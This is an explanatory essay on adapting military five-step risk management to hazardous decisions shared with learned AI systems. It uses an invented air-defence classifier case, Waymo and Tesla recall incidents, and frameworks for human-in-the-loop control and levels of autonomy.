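# Risk management for hazardous decisions shared between people and learned autonomous systems

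## The five-step risk process, learned systems and an example

Operational risk management is a five-step procedure that the people who plan and carry out an activity repeat to identify, assess, control, accept and supervise its risks. Armed forces use it for combat missions, training exercises and long road moves, and hazardous industries use similar procedures. It involves little arithmetic. A team lists what could go wrong, sorts each item by likelihood and severity, decides what to do about it, and asks someone with the authority to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A sergeant with five minutes to plan can use the same steps as a headquarters staff with a month.

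The five-step process developed around mishaps in which people's behavior varied and equipment mostly worked as designed. Some hazardous decisions now depend partly on software trained on data, and its errors are hard to predict. How the five steps work determines whether they still work for these decisions and what has to change in them.

The US Army published its first risk management doctrine in April 1998 and widened it in 2006 to cover all activities, on and off duty. The edition used here is the U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021), numbered ATP 5-19. The Air Force and Space Force equivalent is the Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management (RM) Guidelines and Tools* (2022), a pamphlet numbered DAFPAM 90-803. Neither appears to have been replaced. The Federation of American Scientists' unofficial list, *Army Intelligence and Security Doctrine*, still shows the November 2021 manual,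 though with a caution that some of its versions may be out of date. The pamphlet's parent regulation, the Department of the Air Force's *Risk Management* (2026), replaced a 2019 version in January 2026 but still refers readers to the March 2022 pamphlet for the full account of the risk matrix.

### The five steps

The first step is to identify the hazards. A hazard is a condition with the potential to cause injury, damage or mission failure, and the U.S. Army suggests tracing each one from a source through a mechanism to an outcome. In the Army manual's example, a wet road (the source) causes a vehicle to hydroplane (the mechanism), and the vehicle leaves the road and hits a tree (the outcome). Planners keep asking why until they have no further answer. Tripping does not count as a hazard, because something made the person trip, and the control has to address that cause. To avoid missing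 whole classes of hazard, planners work through a fixed checklist that covers the mission, the enemy, terrain and weather, the troops and their equipment, the time available, and the civilians nearby. The Department of the Air Force pamphlet advises finishing the list of hazards before treating any of them, because a team that stops to fix the first hazard it finds may never reach a worse one.

In step two, planners assess each hazard by estimating how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be, then looking up the level of risk in a matrix. Both estimates depend on exposure, which is how often and how long people or equipment are subject to the hazard.

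In step three, planners develop controls and a commander makes the risk decision. A control is an action taken to remove a hazard or reduce its risk. The Air Force pamphlet ranks designing the hazard out as the best option, for instance with flight-control parts that a mechanic cannot connect the wrong way round. Safety devices such as seat belts rank second, warning devices such as a low-altitude alarm third, and procedures and training last. After choosing the controls, planners use the matrix again to assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once controls are in place.

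Risk acceptance is the decision by an authorized person to proceed with that residual risk. Commanders set a risk tolerance in advance, and a leader who cannot bring the risk within it must pass the decision up the chain of command. A mission's overall residual risk is at least as high as that of its worst hazard, and a commander may rate it higher if several small hazards could combine.

Step four is to implement the controls by turning them into orders, drills and equipment, with named people responsible. The standard worksheet has to record at least what each control is, who carries it out and how. This step matters because the residual risk that the commander accepted in step three is a forecast that holds only if people put the controls in place.

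Step five is to supervise and evaluate. Leaders check that the controls are still in place and working, look for hazards that nobody listed, and feed what they learn back into step one. The U.S. Army's main worry at this step is that success makes units careless. Units entering an area with roadside bombs take every precaution at first, but let the precautions lapse after some months without an incident.

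The two services distinguish between deliberate and real-time risk management. Deliberate risk management happens before the activity, preferably in a group, and leaves a written record. Real-time risk management happens during the activity, when someone has to assess a new or changing situation in their head. The Department of the Air Force pamphlet acknowledges that the lack of time can make real-time decisions riskier. It also says that anyone of any rank may call "knock-it-off" or "timeout", which stops all current action until the group has considered the concern, and no commander may override the call. Real-time risk management relies heavily on the training, equipment and agreed limits that deliberate risk management has already put in place.

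### Severity, probability and the matrix

The U.S. Army uses four levels of severity. Catastrophic means death or permanent total disability, the loss of a mission-critical system, or complete mission failure. Critical means permanent partial disability, at least three people in hospital, or extensive damage. Moderate means minor damage or days lost to injury, and negligible means injuries that need first aid. The Air Force pamphlet adds that assessors should rate the worst outcome they can reasonably expect, which keeps them from rating a hazard by its usual, milder result.

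There are five levels of probability: frequent, likely, occasional, seldom and unlikely. Combining the two scales gives twenty cells and four levels of risk.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
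| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The 2026 Department of the Air Force instruction prints the same twenty cells, with the last probability level renamed "rarely".

In the top row, which covers events that could kill someone, the risk level is never low, however improbable the event. The level stays the same when the probability drops from frequent to likely, or from occasional to seldom. A control can therefore make a fatal event much less likely without changing the level that the commander sees.

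The U.S. Army gives rough numbers for two of its probability levels. "Frequent" means a harmful event in about 500 exposures without proper controls, and "likely" means one in about 1,000. The three lower levels have only descriptions and examples. An occasional event may or may not happen during a unit's deployment. The examples are fratricide (the unintentional killing or wounding of friendly or neutral people by friendly fire) and the detonation of unexploded ordnance. A seldom event usually needs several things to go wrong at once. An unlikely event is possible, but planners assume that it will not happen.

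These anchors are less precise than they look. The top two levels differ by a factor of two, while the three levels for anything rarer than one in 1,000 have no numbers. The unit of measurement also changes partway down the scale, from a single exposure to a whole deployment. The manual does not define an exposure. For a convoy, it might be a vehicle, a journey or a day on the road, and that choice alone can move a hazard by a level.

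The Department of the Air Force pamphlet instead gives numbers for all five levels based on the chance that the event happens at least once in the life of a system. Frequent means more than 10 per cent, likely 1 to 10 per cent, and occasional 0.1 to 1 per cent. Seldom means from 0.1 per cent down to one in a million, and unlikely means anything below that.

If each exposure carries an independent chance p of harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in n exposures is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which converts one scale to the other. A system that meets a one-in-1,000 hazard 1,000 times in its life has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one event. This hazard is "likely" by the Army's anchor and well inside "frequent" by the Air Force's bands. To fall in the Air Force's "occasional" band over the same 1,000 exposures, it would need a chance per exposure between roughly one in a million and one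 in 100,000. Two officers who both report an "occasional" risk of death may therefore mean very different rates.

The wide probability bands also hide differences within a risk level. On the Air Force's numbers, "occasional" and "seldom" together span a ten-thousandfold range of probability, and a catastrophic hazard anywhere in that range is rated "high".

Even with crude inputs, the matrix still works tolerably well for ranking hazards and referring the serious ones to someone senior enough. The Army tells soldiers that technical competence, experience and lessons learned outweigh "any set of alphanumeric codes", which is sound advice where the experience exists. The manual bases probability estimates on what others have met in similar situations, so the method is most reliable for familiar hazards.

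### Where people enter the text

The Department of the Air Force pamphlet organises the search for causes using a model of five overlapping parts, which account for both successes and mishaps. Man is the people doing the work, and machine is their equipment. Media is the environment, such as cloud cover or gravel. Management is the standards, procedures and limits that govern how the other parts interact. Mission is the result everyone is working towards.

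The entry for man describes man as the "Area of greatest variability and thus the source of the majority of risks" and gives a long list of reasons, including fatigue, distraction, overload, peer pressure, overconfidence and poor communication. The much shorter entry for machine covers the reliability of the design, the quality of maintenance, the supply of parts and the clarity of the technical manuals. Elsewhere, the pamphlet recommends failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for working out what happens when each component breaks. But the machine failures it covers come from bad design, wear or lack of care. The list has no obvious place for a machine that is in perfect order but makes a poor judgement.

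The controls also treat people as the variable part. The U.S. Army gives nine criteria for an effective control, and three concern the people who will apply it: whether they have the training, whether their leaders will enforce the standard, and whether each individual has the self-discipline to keep to it. The manual's worked examples come mostly from vehicle operations, where supervisors check loads before a vehicle leaves, train drivers before licensing them, and spot-check crews. Ways of putting controls into effect include drills in recognising aircraft silhouettes and refresher training for air-defence crews in telling friend from threat. These are sensible measures against a gunner mistaking one aircraft for another, but they were never meant to correct the same mistake in software, whose errors have different causes and patterns.

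The Air Force ranks training last in its order of preference because the more a system depends on people, the more its performance can vary. According to the pamphlet, however, redesigning equipment already in service is slow and expensive, and changing a procedure is normally the cheapest option. Units in the field therefore end up with controls that rely on people, even when everyone agrees that engineering would be better.

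According to the Department of the Air Force pamphlet, military safety centres and the National Safety Council, a US non-profit body, cite management processes in as many as 80 per cent of reported mishaps. The pamphlet cites no study for the figure, and "as many as" makes it a ceiling, so it is better evidence of what safety staff believe than of a measured rate. It does not contradict the claim about human variability, because one mishap can have several causes. If a tired driver leaves the road after being rostered for a third night shift in a row, both human variability and management contributed. The management half of the model is more useful to anyone bringing new technology into a hazardous job, since managers decide what to buy, how to train for it and how many screens one person has to watch.

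Risk management can also fail because units don't follow the procedure. In Fort Leonard Wood's *The Application of the U.S. Army RM Process is Broken* (December 2024), Major Courtney Zimmerman, who heads instruction at an Army school, argues that staffs planning operations seldom state the risk to the force or to the mission, and that a single leader in each organisation should be responsible for the process. Zimmerman relies on professional judgement, not a survey, but the complaint is a good reason not to assume that units do what the manual describes.

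This doctrine treats artificial intelligence only as an aid. The 2026 Department of the Air Force instruction recommends using it for training and for analysing risk. The instruction's ten categories of hazard include malfunctioning equipment, inaccurate data, cyber attack and human error. None specifically covers a trained system that gives a wrong answer while working normally. A careful planner could fit such a case into one of the categories, but nothing in the list would prompt anyone to look for it.

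### Learned systems and distribution shift

A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules its designers wrote. Rule-based automation has run in hazardous settings for generations. A railway interlocking, for example, will not show a green signal unless the points ahead are locked. Other engineers can read that rule, and if the signal shows green at the wrong moment, an investigator can trace the fault to a rule or a part. Large sets of rules can interact in ways that surprise the engineers who wrote them, but people can still inspect the rules.

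Nobody writes the corresponding rules for a learned system. Suppose a chemical plant wants software that listens to its pumps and flags the ones whose bearings are about to fail. Developers collect thousands of recordings and label each with the right answer, "healthy" or "failing". They start with a mathematical formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which at first produce worthless guesses. A training program runs a recording through the formula, measures how far the guess was from the right answer, and nudges every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. The resulting formula does well on the recordings, but it may contain millions of parameters, and no single one stands for "a grinding noise means trouble".

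A system that sorts things into categories is called a classifier. It typically produces a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which a pump is labelled as failing. Lowering the threshold catches more failing pumps but also raises more false alarms. The developers test the classifier on recordings held back from training and count its mistakes.

That count is an average over the recordings in the test, and it applies to the plant only as far as conditions there resemble those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a learned system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of recordings from pumps at normal load and 10 per cent from pumps at high load, and that 95 per cent of the test recordings came from pumps at normal load. The error rate in the test is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or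 about 1.5 per cent. If half the plant's pumps run at high load during a busy summer, the error rate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10, or 5.5 per cent, even though the software has not changed.

That is a mild form of shift, because the test included some high-load pumps and a careful developer could have reported the two rates separately. Shift is worse when the test never included the new conditions. For example, the plant might install a new model of pump that, when working properly, hums at the same pitch as the old model did when it was failing. The classifier learned only the link between sound and condition, which no longer holds for those pumps, and the original test results do not show how often it will now be wrong. It will usually still produce a label, perhaps with a high score.

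Rule-based automation can also meet unforeseen conditions. A rule that assumes a certain model of pump fails when the pump is replaced with a different model. But an engineer can find that assumption in a document and check whether it is still true, whereas a learned system's assumptions are implicit in its data. Developers and users therefore try to write down an operating envelope, the conditions under which a system has been shown to work and is allowed to be used. The envelope fits naturally into the five-step process, since both services already expect leaders to reassess risk when people, equipment or the mission change. However, a shift can begin while all of these look the same on paper.

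### The airfield example

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. It is simple enough to carry through each step of the process.

An air-defence post protects a military airfield. Its radar records the successive positions of each nearby aircraft as a track. A learned classifier labels each track "friendly" or "hostile" based on features such as speed, height, route and any reply to the radar's coded identification signal. An operator must confirm or reject every hostile label, and no weapon fires without the operator's confirmation. If there is time, the operator can look at the radar picture, check the flight schedule and try to contact the aircraft by radio.

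In an ordinary month about 600 friendly tracks and 20 hostile ones appear.

The classifier is a decision-support system, which informs, ranks or recommends but does not carry out the action. The decision about an aircraft labelled hostile is shared, because the outcome depends on both the operator's judgement and the learned system's output. The post therefore has two chances to identify a friendly aircraft correctly. How much the second chance helps depends on how often the operator catches a wrong label, which cannot be inferred just from having a person at the console.

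The hazard to manage is engaging a friendly aircraft, although in the Army's terms that is strictly the outcome. The source is a classifier that sometimes labels a friendly aircraft hostile, and the mechanism is an operator who confirms the label. Calling the outcome the hazard is fine as long as the source and mechanism are kept in mind, because a control can act on any of the three.

Severity is easy to assess because shooting down a friendly aircraft will very probably kill its crew, which makes the event catastrophic and puts it in the top row of the matrix. The risk is then extremely high if the event is frequent or likely, high if it is occasional or seldom, and medium if it is unlikely. The U.S. Army gives fratricide as an example of an occasional event, which would make the risk here high, but that example describes fratricide in general and cannot show how a particular classifier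 and operator perform together.

The opposite error is labelling a hostile aircraft as friendly, which could kill people on the airfield. Under this procedure the operator reviews only hostile labels, so nobody checks for this error.

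## How a learned system's errors differ from human errors

US Army Europe's guide *AE Pam 385-15-6* (2019) puts human error at 80 per cent of the causes of accidents. Whatever the true share, military risk management relies on five assumptions about human error: past mishaps predict future ones, errors vary from person to person, people show signs of strain before it causes harm, training and discipline correct errors, and the person can explain the error afterwards. All five are roughly true of people, but each fails in a different way for learned systems.

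Most of the cases below come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi service, because US law requires vehicle makers to file dated recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while armed forces rarely publish anything comparable. A Waymo car combines learned components with other software, and the reports seldom identify which part failed. These cases also show the machine's errors without a driver there to catch them.

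### Past mishaps as a guide

The U.S. Army lists accident data among its tools for finding hazards, and asks planners to estimate probability and severity from similar past events. This works for people because the causes of human error change slowly. Fog, ice and a missed night's sleep will affect next year's drivers much as they affected last year's.

Which situations count as similar for a learned system depends on its training data, and a planner cannot judge that by looking at the physical surroundings. Project Maven, a US military programme, uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI recounts that Maven's image-recognition software was trained mainly on data from the American campaign in Afghanistan and was of little use for following refugee movements in Ukraine when Russia invaded. Data from Ukraine then had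 to be added to the training data. ARI warns that such software gives confident output outside its training conditions and that operators cannot reliably spot the errors. In the Ukraine case, users did notice the problem, which is less serious than errors going unnoticed.

A clean record can mislead, because every copy of a learned system may share a fault that has not yet caused an incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On faster roads, the software could slow for standing water without stopping. Regulators described this as the first incident, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Yet the recall covered 3,791 vehicles, some built as early as March 2022, and regulators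 put the share with the defect at 100 per cent. By that account, all of these cars already had the fault on 19 April, but there had been no flood incident from which to estimate the risk. Accident statistics for human drivers would have identified flooded roads as a hazard, but could not have shown how often this software would drive into one.

### Errors in many places at once

Suppose friendly aircraft approach ten airfields, each with its own operator, by an unusual route that fools one operator in ten. If the operators judge independently, about one of the ten will misidentify the aircraft. The chance that all ten will is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion.

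Now suppose all ten airfields use the same classifier, and there is a one-in-ten chance that its training has left it with the wrong answer for that route. If it has, all ten labels are wrong; otherwise, all ten are right. The expected number of errors is one in both cases, so comparing average error rates would not reveal the difference. The cases differ in dependence, the degree to which one failure makes another more likely.

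Real cases fall between fully independent and identical errors. Operators who went to the same school share some mistakes, and copies of a classifier receive slightly different radar data. But Waymo's freeway errors in the spring of 2026 seem much closer to identical. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records five events on 19 April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo reported that all 3,871 vehicles covered by the recall had the defect.

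Identical copies can also be repaired quickly. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had the new version by 29 June. No army could retrain 3,871 drivers that quickly. However, an incomplete repair spreads just as fast. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo filed another recall that month and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

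### Signs of strain

U.S. Army planners consider their troops' training and morale, and each person's physical and emotional health. A sergeant who sees a driver yawning, or knows that a gunner arrived last week, can change the roster. Some people hide their tiredness and many rested people make mistakes, but the supervisor has some evidence of who is more likely to make one.

A learned system that is failing looks the same as one that is working, since it produces answers either way. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warned naval readers that people handle dirt on a lens or noise in a video feed far better than image models do, and that training a model to handle one kind of distortion does not help it with others. Image models have improved since 2022 and the gap may have narrowed, but a more accurate model can still be wrong without any outward change.

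Designers can try to build in a warning signal. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" relies on cameras and has a check meant to detect poor visibility and alert the driver to take over. In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation into nine crashes in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the regulator as saying that, in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired view, or gave no alert, until immediately before impact. Tesla later improved the check, but the new version would have affected only three of the nine crashes. These are statements from an investigation, not a finding of defect. If they are correct, the conditions that impaired the cameras also caused the check to fail, and a driver waiting for the alert had less protection than the system was designed to provide.

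A learned system's inexperience is also hidden. Everyone in a unit can see which soldier is new, but a classifier moved to a new region shows the same labels on the same screen as before.

### Correction by training and discipline

The U.S. Army looks for the root cause of a hazard in inadequate support, standards or training, and in failures by leaders and individuals. For most of these, the remedy is clear from the cause. If a driver keeps rolling through stop signs, an instructor can drill him on stopping, which is unlikely to change how he reverses a trailer.

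Retraining a learned system to improve its response to one situation can alter its responses to others, because the same parameters serve many situations. Even a deliberate change to one component can disrupt the components that use its output.

A change to one part of Waymo's software produced dangerous behaviour in another. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the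 Austin school district documented 19 illegal passes, one while a student was still in the road. Waymo did not specify whether the new prediction method involved retraining.

Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after it was sent (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March 2026, but even so, the problem would have taken months to fix.

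After installing an update, a unit is operating a partly new system, so its earlier experience is a less reliable guide to how the system will behave. Discipline has no effect on software, and the nearest equivalent is to hold accountable the people who build, approve and update it.

### Explanations after the event

Military investigators classify human errors with a standard scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). The Department of Defense's *DoD HFACS Version 7.0* recommends using it to draft interview questions and to find out why a mishap happened as well as what happened. The later *DoD HFACS 8.0 Guide* (2023) cautions that one person's failure is rarely the sole cause of a mishap. Even so, an interview can reveal details no instrument recorded, such as a radio remark that led an operator to expect an attack.

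With older automation, engineers could often explain the machine's part in an accident. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Jatho and Kroll recount that the ship's Aegis combat system had reassigned the airliner's original tracking number to a distant fighter. When someone asked about the old number, the operator correctly described a descending fighter, and the crew fired at the airliner. Each step in this sequence can be understood, and ARI notes that Aegis runs on if-then rules that engineers can trace.

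A learned system has no such rules to trace, so after an error engineers reconstruct a cause from recorded data. Some systems can also generate an explanation in words, but that text is another output of the software and may not match the process that produced the error. A reconstruction can also remain uncertain, as Waymo's account of the May freeway incidents shows. The NHTSA report of 2 July 2026, more than six weeks later, attributes them to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first fault would mean that the car detected the zone but ranked it too low, while the second would mean that it never detected the zone. The report leaves open whether one or both occurred.

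People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own errors, so interviews are not fully reliable. When a learned system makes the error, investigators lose the chance to ask follow-up questions of someone who was there. But engineers can often replay recorded data through the software and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a human operator.

### Where the learned system is more predictable

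Given the same traffic and software version, the airfield's classifier will perform the same at four in the morning as at four in the afternoon, while its operator will probably be affected by fatigue. Developers can also run thousands of test tracks through it without degrading its performance or training it on the answers.

Waymo's driverless cars had travelled more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, according to NHTSA figures reported by NPR. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would need over 8,000 years to produce as much evidence about their driving. Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and two independent analyses support its claim to be safer. The cars that drove past school buses belong to the same fleet, so a low overall rate of harm can exist alongside a specific, repeated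 fault. Someone planning a school run needs to know about both.

Outscoring people on a recognition test, even an extensive one, doesn't establish that a machine is better at choosing targets. General Mike Murray, who then led the command responsible for modernising the US Army, suggested in 2021 that if a gunner had to recognise 90 per cent of vehicles on flash cards, a well-trained algorithm should be able to do better. Jatho and Kroll reply that the cards test only a small part of what the gunner does. The gunner also judges why something in the scene might be a target, and has some sense of when they are unsure.

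### How much of the procedure has to change

One response to these differences is to keep the five steps and use better information in them. The U.S. Army says that the process applies to all types of operations, tasks and activities. Its tools for finding hazards already include what-if war-gaming and change analysis, and both suit a software update. Waymo followed a similar sequence when it dealt with the flooded road. It tightened its weather restrictions the same day, gave every affected car an interim update, and began a recall four days later. On this view, planners need new entries in their lists of hazards, error rates from tests, and a rule that they return to step one after every update.

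The sequence holds up, but two of its working rules cause difficulty. Under the manual, probability and severity are independent measures, and planners should preferably divide a complex mission into subtasks and assess the hazards of each. If the systems at ten airfields share a fault, planners at each airfield can report a small chance of losing one friendly aircraft while nobody reports the chance of losing ten in a night. More accurate figures from each airfield would not fix this, because they would not show how the risks at the airfields are connected.

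Another objection is to the risk score itself. In *Airmen as Bold Risk Takers*, a thesis for the US Air War College, Zall (2017) argues that American doctrine confuses risk with hazard and obscures uncertainty. In an example Zall borrows from the writer Glyn Holton, someone jumps from an aircraft without a parachute. The hazard is extreme, but on Holton's definition there is no risk because the outcome is certain. In Zall's view, Air Force scoring masks how much experts don't know by combining their opinions about known hazards into one result.

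The thesis illustrates this with a hypothetical choice between bombing a studio that makes terrorist propaganda and launching a cyber attack through its heating controls. Each method has about an 85 per cent chance of working once delivered. The bombers would face dangerous defences that intelligence staff have studied at length, while the cyber attack would endanger no aircrew but rely on a recently developed technique. Standard scoring favours the cyber attack, but Zall wants planners to compare the unknowns in each option as well.

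Zall was not writing about learned systems, but this criticism applies to them too. Suppose planners rate the probability of a fatal engagement as "seldom" for each of two classifiers. The first rating is based on long trials at this airfield, and the second on a manufacturer's assurance from a different climate. The matrix rates both risks as high and does not show the commander how the evidence differs. Planners could enter "frequent" whenever the probability is unknown, but then every untested system that might kill someone would be rated extremely high risk, and the matrix would no longer separate systems that are merely unfamiliar from dangerous ones.

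Zall's remedy is less convincing here. The thesis recommends defining risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and letting junior commanders make risk decisions so that they can seize opportunities. But the commander of one air-defence post sees only one console and is badly placed to notice a fault that all ten share. Taken strictly, Holton's definition also wrongly implies that a post certain to shoot down a particular friendly aircraft poses no risk to it. It would be enough to keep the score and record beside it how much evidence supports the probability.

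In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) shifts attention from the model to the team that uses it. Pfaff is mainly concerned with AI that drafts plans or predicts what an enemy will do. Nobody can check such output in advance, and a failed plan may still have been the best one available. Pfaff therefore proposes assessing "fit", which is whether people and machines together form an intelligible picture of the situation, draw plausible conclusions from it, and revise both as conditions change. A reliable model does not guarantee fit, partly because people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails.

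Pfaff accepts that reliability remains a reasonable standard for classifiers, because operators can in principle verify a label and have a faulty model retrained. The airfield case is a classification problem, since the aircraft is either friendly or not. But Pfaff concedes slightly too much. Operators may be able to verify the label only after the missile has been fired, and the school-bus case is a reason not to assume that a software change will leave the system's other behavior unchanged.

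Fit has weaknesses as a safety standard. Pfaff compares good-enough performance to that of a predator, which does not have to catch everything it chases. That standard may suit a staff that produces and revises many plans, but it is a poor one for preventing fratricide. The commentary also sets no threshold for when a commander should judge the fit too poor. *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation* (Vuletić, 2026) likewise attributes risk to the whole arrangement of people, software and institutions, and describes how a doubtful classification on a shared display can become the reference point for several levels of command. Its argument is conceptual and includes no data. Jatho and Kroll had already made the practical point in a form a unit could test, proposing that it measure the people and the machine together as one system. For the airfield, that means testing the classifier and also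 the whole post, with its operator, flight schedule and radio.

None of these proposals will help much if staffs seldom apply the procedure properly to operations, as Major Zimmerman complained in the article from Fort Leonard Wood. Zimmerman blames poor application, and possibly a lack of education, rather than the steps in the procedure. According to Zimmerman, many soldiers think risk management is for garrison and not for combat. Zimmerman wants staffs to assign each risk to a phase of the operation and link it to a decision the commander will have to make.

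The article does not discuss AI, but Zimmerman's observation that the process becomes blurred at higher echelons matters a good deal for learned systems. A fault shared by ten airfields is visible mainly to a headquarters that oversees all ten. The assessment learned systems most need would therefore fall to the staffs Zimmerman thinks are least clear about how to do it.

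## Describing who decides what, and in how much time

Before step one of the process, someone has to write down which parts of a shared decision people make and which parts the software makes, because planners cannot list the hazards without knowing this. At the airfield post, software detects, labels and ranks the aircraft before the operator decides whether to fire. A planner who writes only "operator approves engagement" will look for hazards in the operator's work and miss those in the software's detection, labelling and ranking.

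### Breaking the decision into parts

The planner first lists the sub-decisions in the order they happen. Seven verbs cover most cases: detect, classify, rank, recommend, approve, act and stop. In the chemical plant with the failing pumps, microphones pick up the sound and the classifier labels each pump. Maintenance software then ranks the suspect pumps by urgency and recommends shutting some down. A supervisor approves the shutdowns, and a technician closes the valves. Ranking is easy to leave out, but if the software flags thirty pumps and the supervisor has time for only ten, the eleventh keeps running because of its rank, though nobody at the plant would say they had decided that.

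The planner writes who or what makes each sub-decision beside it. The entry should name a specific post or piece of software, because "the system" could mean either. It should also record whether the software is learned or follows written rules, since the two fail in different ways.

The next thing to describe is the information each party has at that moment. A 2024 UK government concept note on human-machine decisions, by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, gives the easy case of someone in a car who confirms a navigation instruction by looking out of the window at the street name. This works because the street sign does not come from the navigation device. An operator who sees only the software's output or data the software selected may doubt a recommendation but has nothing to check it against.

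Information also goes out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether that approval still covers the individual tanks the drones now detect. A planner who had recorded the age of the commander's information would have seen the problem before launch.

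The last two entries are who can reverse the sub-decision and by when. The deadline needs to be a specific length of time, counted from an event people can observe, such as a label appearing on a screen. It also needs a default outcome in case it passes and nobody has done anything.

### Approve, veto or take no part

Most writers on military autonomy sort systems into three categories. A human is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, "on the loop" if the machine acts unless they veto it, and "out of the loop" if they take no part once the system is running. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), draws similar lines. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can step in. An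 autonomous weapon, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

The difference between approval and veto matters most when time runs out. If the system needs approval to act, it does nothing when an overloaded operator fails to respond, and the likely harm is a missed attack. If the operator can only veto, the system goes ahead without a response, and the likely harm is a wrongful attack. Adding alerts to an operator's screen therefore increases a different risk in each arrangement.

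A planner cannot learn from one label for a whole system which decisions people make and which the system makes. According to Just Security, the defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out an entire mission cycle by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which would put the operator in the loop. The same hardware can fit either category, depending on how a unit sets it up and what orders the unit has.

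Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described a starker case to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead launches a radar-guided missile. After flying some distance, the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. The missile is a semi-autonomous weapon, but nobody supervises it after launch, and the radar might be on top of a school. A list of sub-decisions would show the pilot next to "approve" but nobody next to "stop".

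The airfield post is also a mixture, with a person in the loop for aircraft labelled hostile but not for those labelled friendly.

A sub-decision can also move from one category to another. The UK government note places decisions on a sliding scale from human-only to fully machine-made, and lists time, information, risk and trust among the factors that determine where they fall. If time is a factor, a busy night can move a decision along the scale even though the system and its official label stay the same.

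### Five levels of autonomy

Two short papers from the US National Defense University offer finer categories. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how a person can turn from a decision-maker into a supervisor without losing any formal authority. The software prioritises and filters before the person sees anything, so the person still makes the final decision, but from options the software has already narrowed. The pace of operations also leaves less time for reflection. The second paper, also by Annett and Giordano, sets out five levels.

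| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, generates recommendations | Decides directly |
| 2. Advisory | Puts options in order, predicts outcomes | Decides, with structured reliance on the system |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out constrained tasks and adjusts within limits | Oversees and can intervene |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts independently within a defined mission | Designs and authorises beforehand |
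| 5. High | Directs its own actions across complex environments | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action |

Each level has a typical risk and a form of engagement to counter it. At level 2, the risk is a narrowed set of options, and the person has to question the assumptions behind them. At level 3, the risk is passive monitoring, and the papers propose fixed points at which the person must review what the system is doing.

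A planner can use this scheme by assigning a level to each sub-decision instead of to the whole system. At the airfield, the hostile label belongs at level 1 or 2, because an operator decides what to do about it. The friendly label works more like level 4, since it takes an aircraft out of the operator's queue. Rating the whole post at level 2 would therefore understate the level of the friendly label, which is the more worrying of the two.

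The levels are less helpful for borderline cases. Recommendations are level 1 and the ordering of options is level 2, but plenty of software does both. No level specifies a time. The papers call the effects on people's thinking measurable but give no measurements. Their definition of meaningful human involvement is also loose enough that a level 5 weapon nobody is watching could meet it. It requires an ability to understand, allow, challenge "and/or" override the system's outputs, either at the point of decision or through earlier authority over the design.

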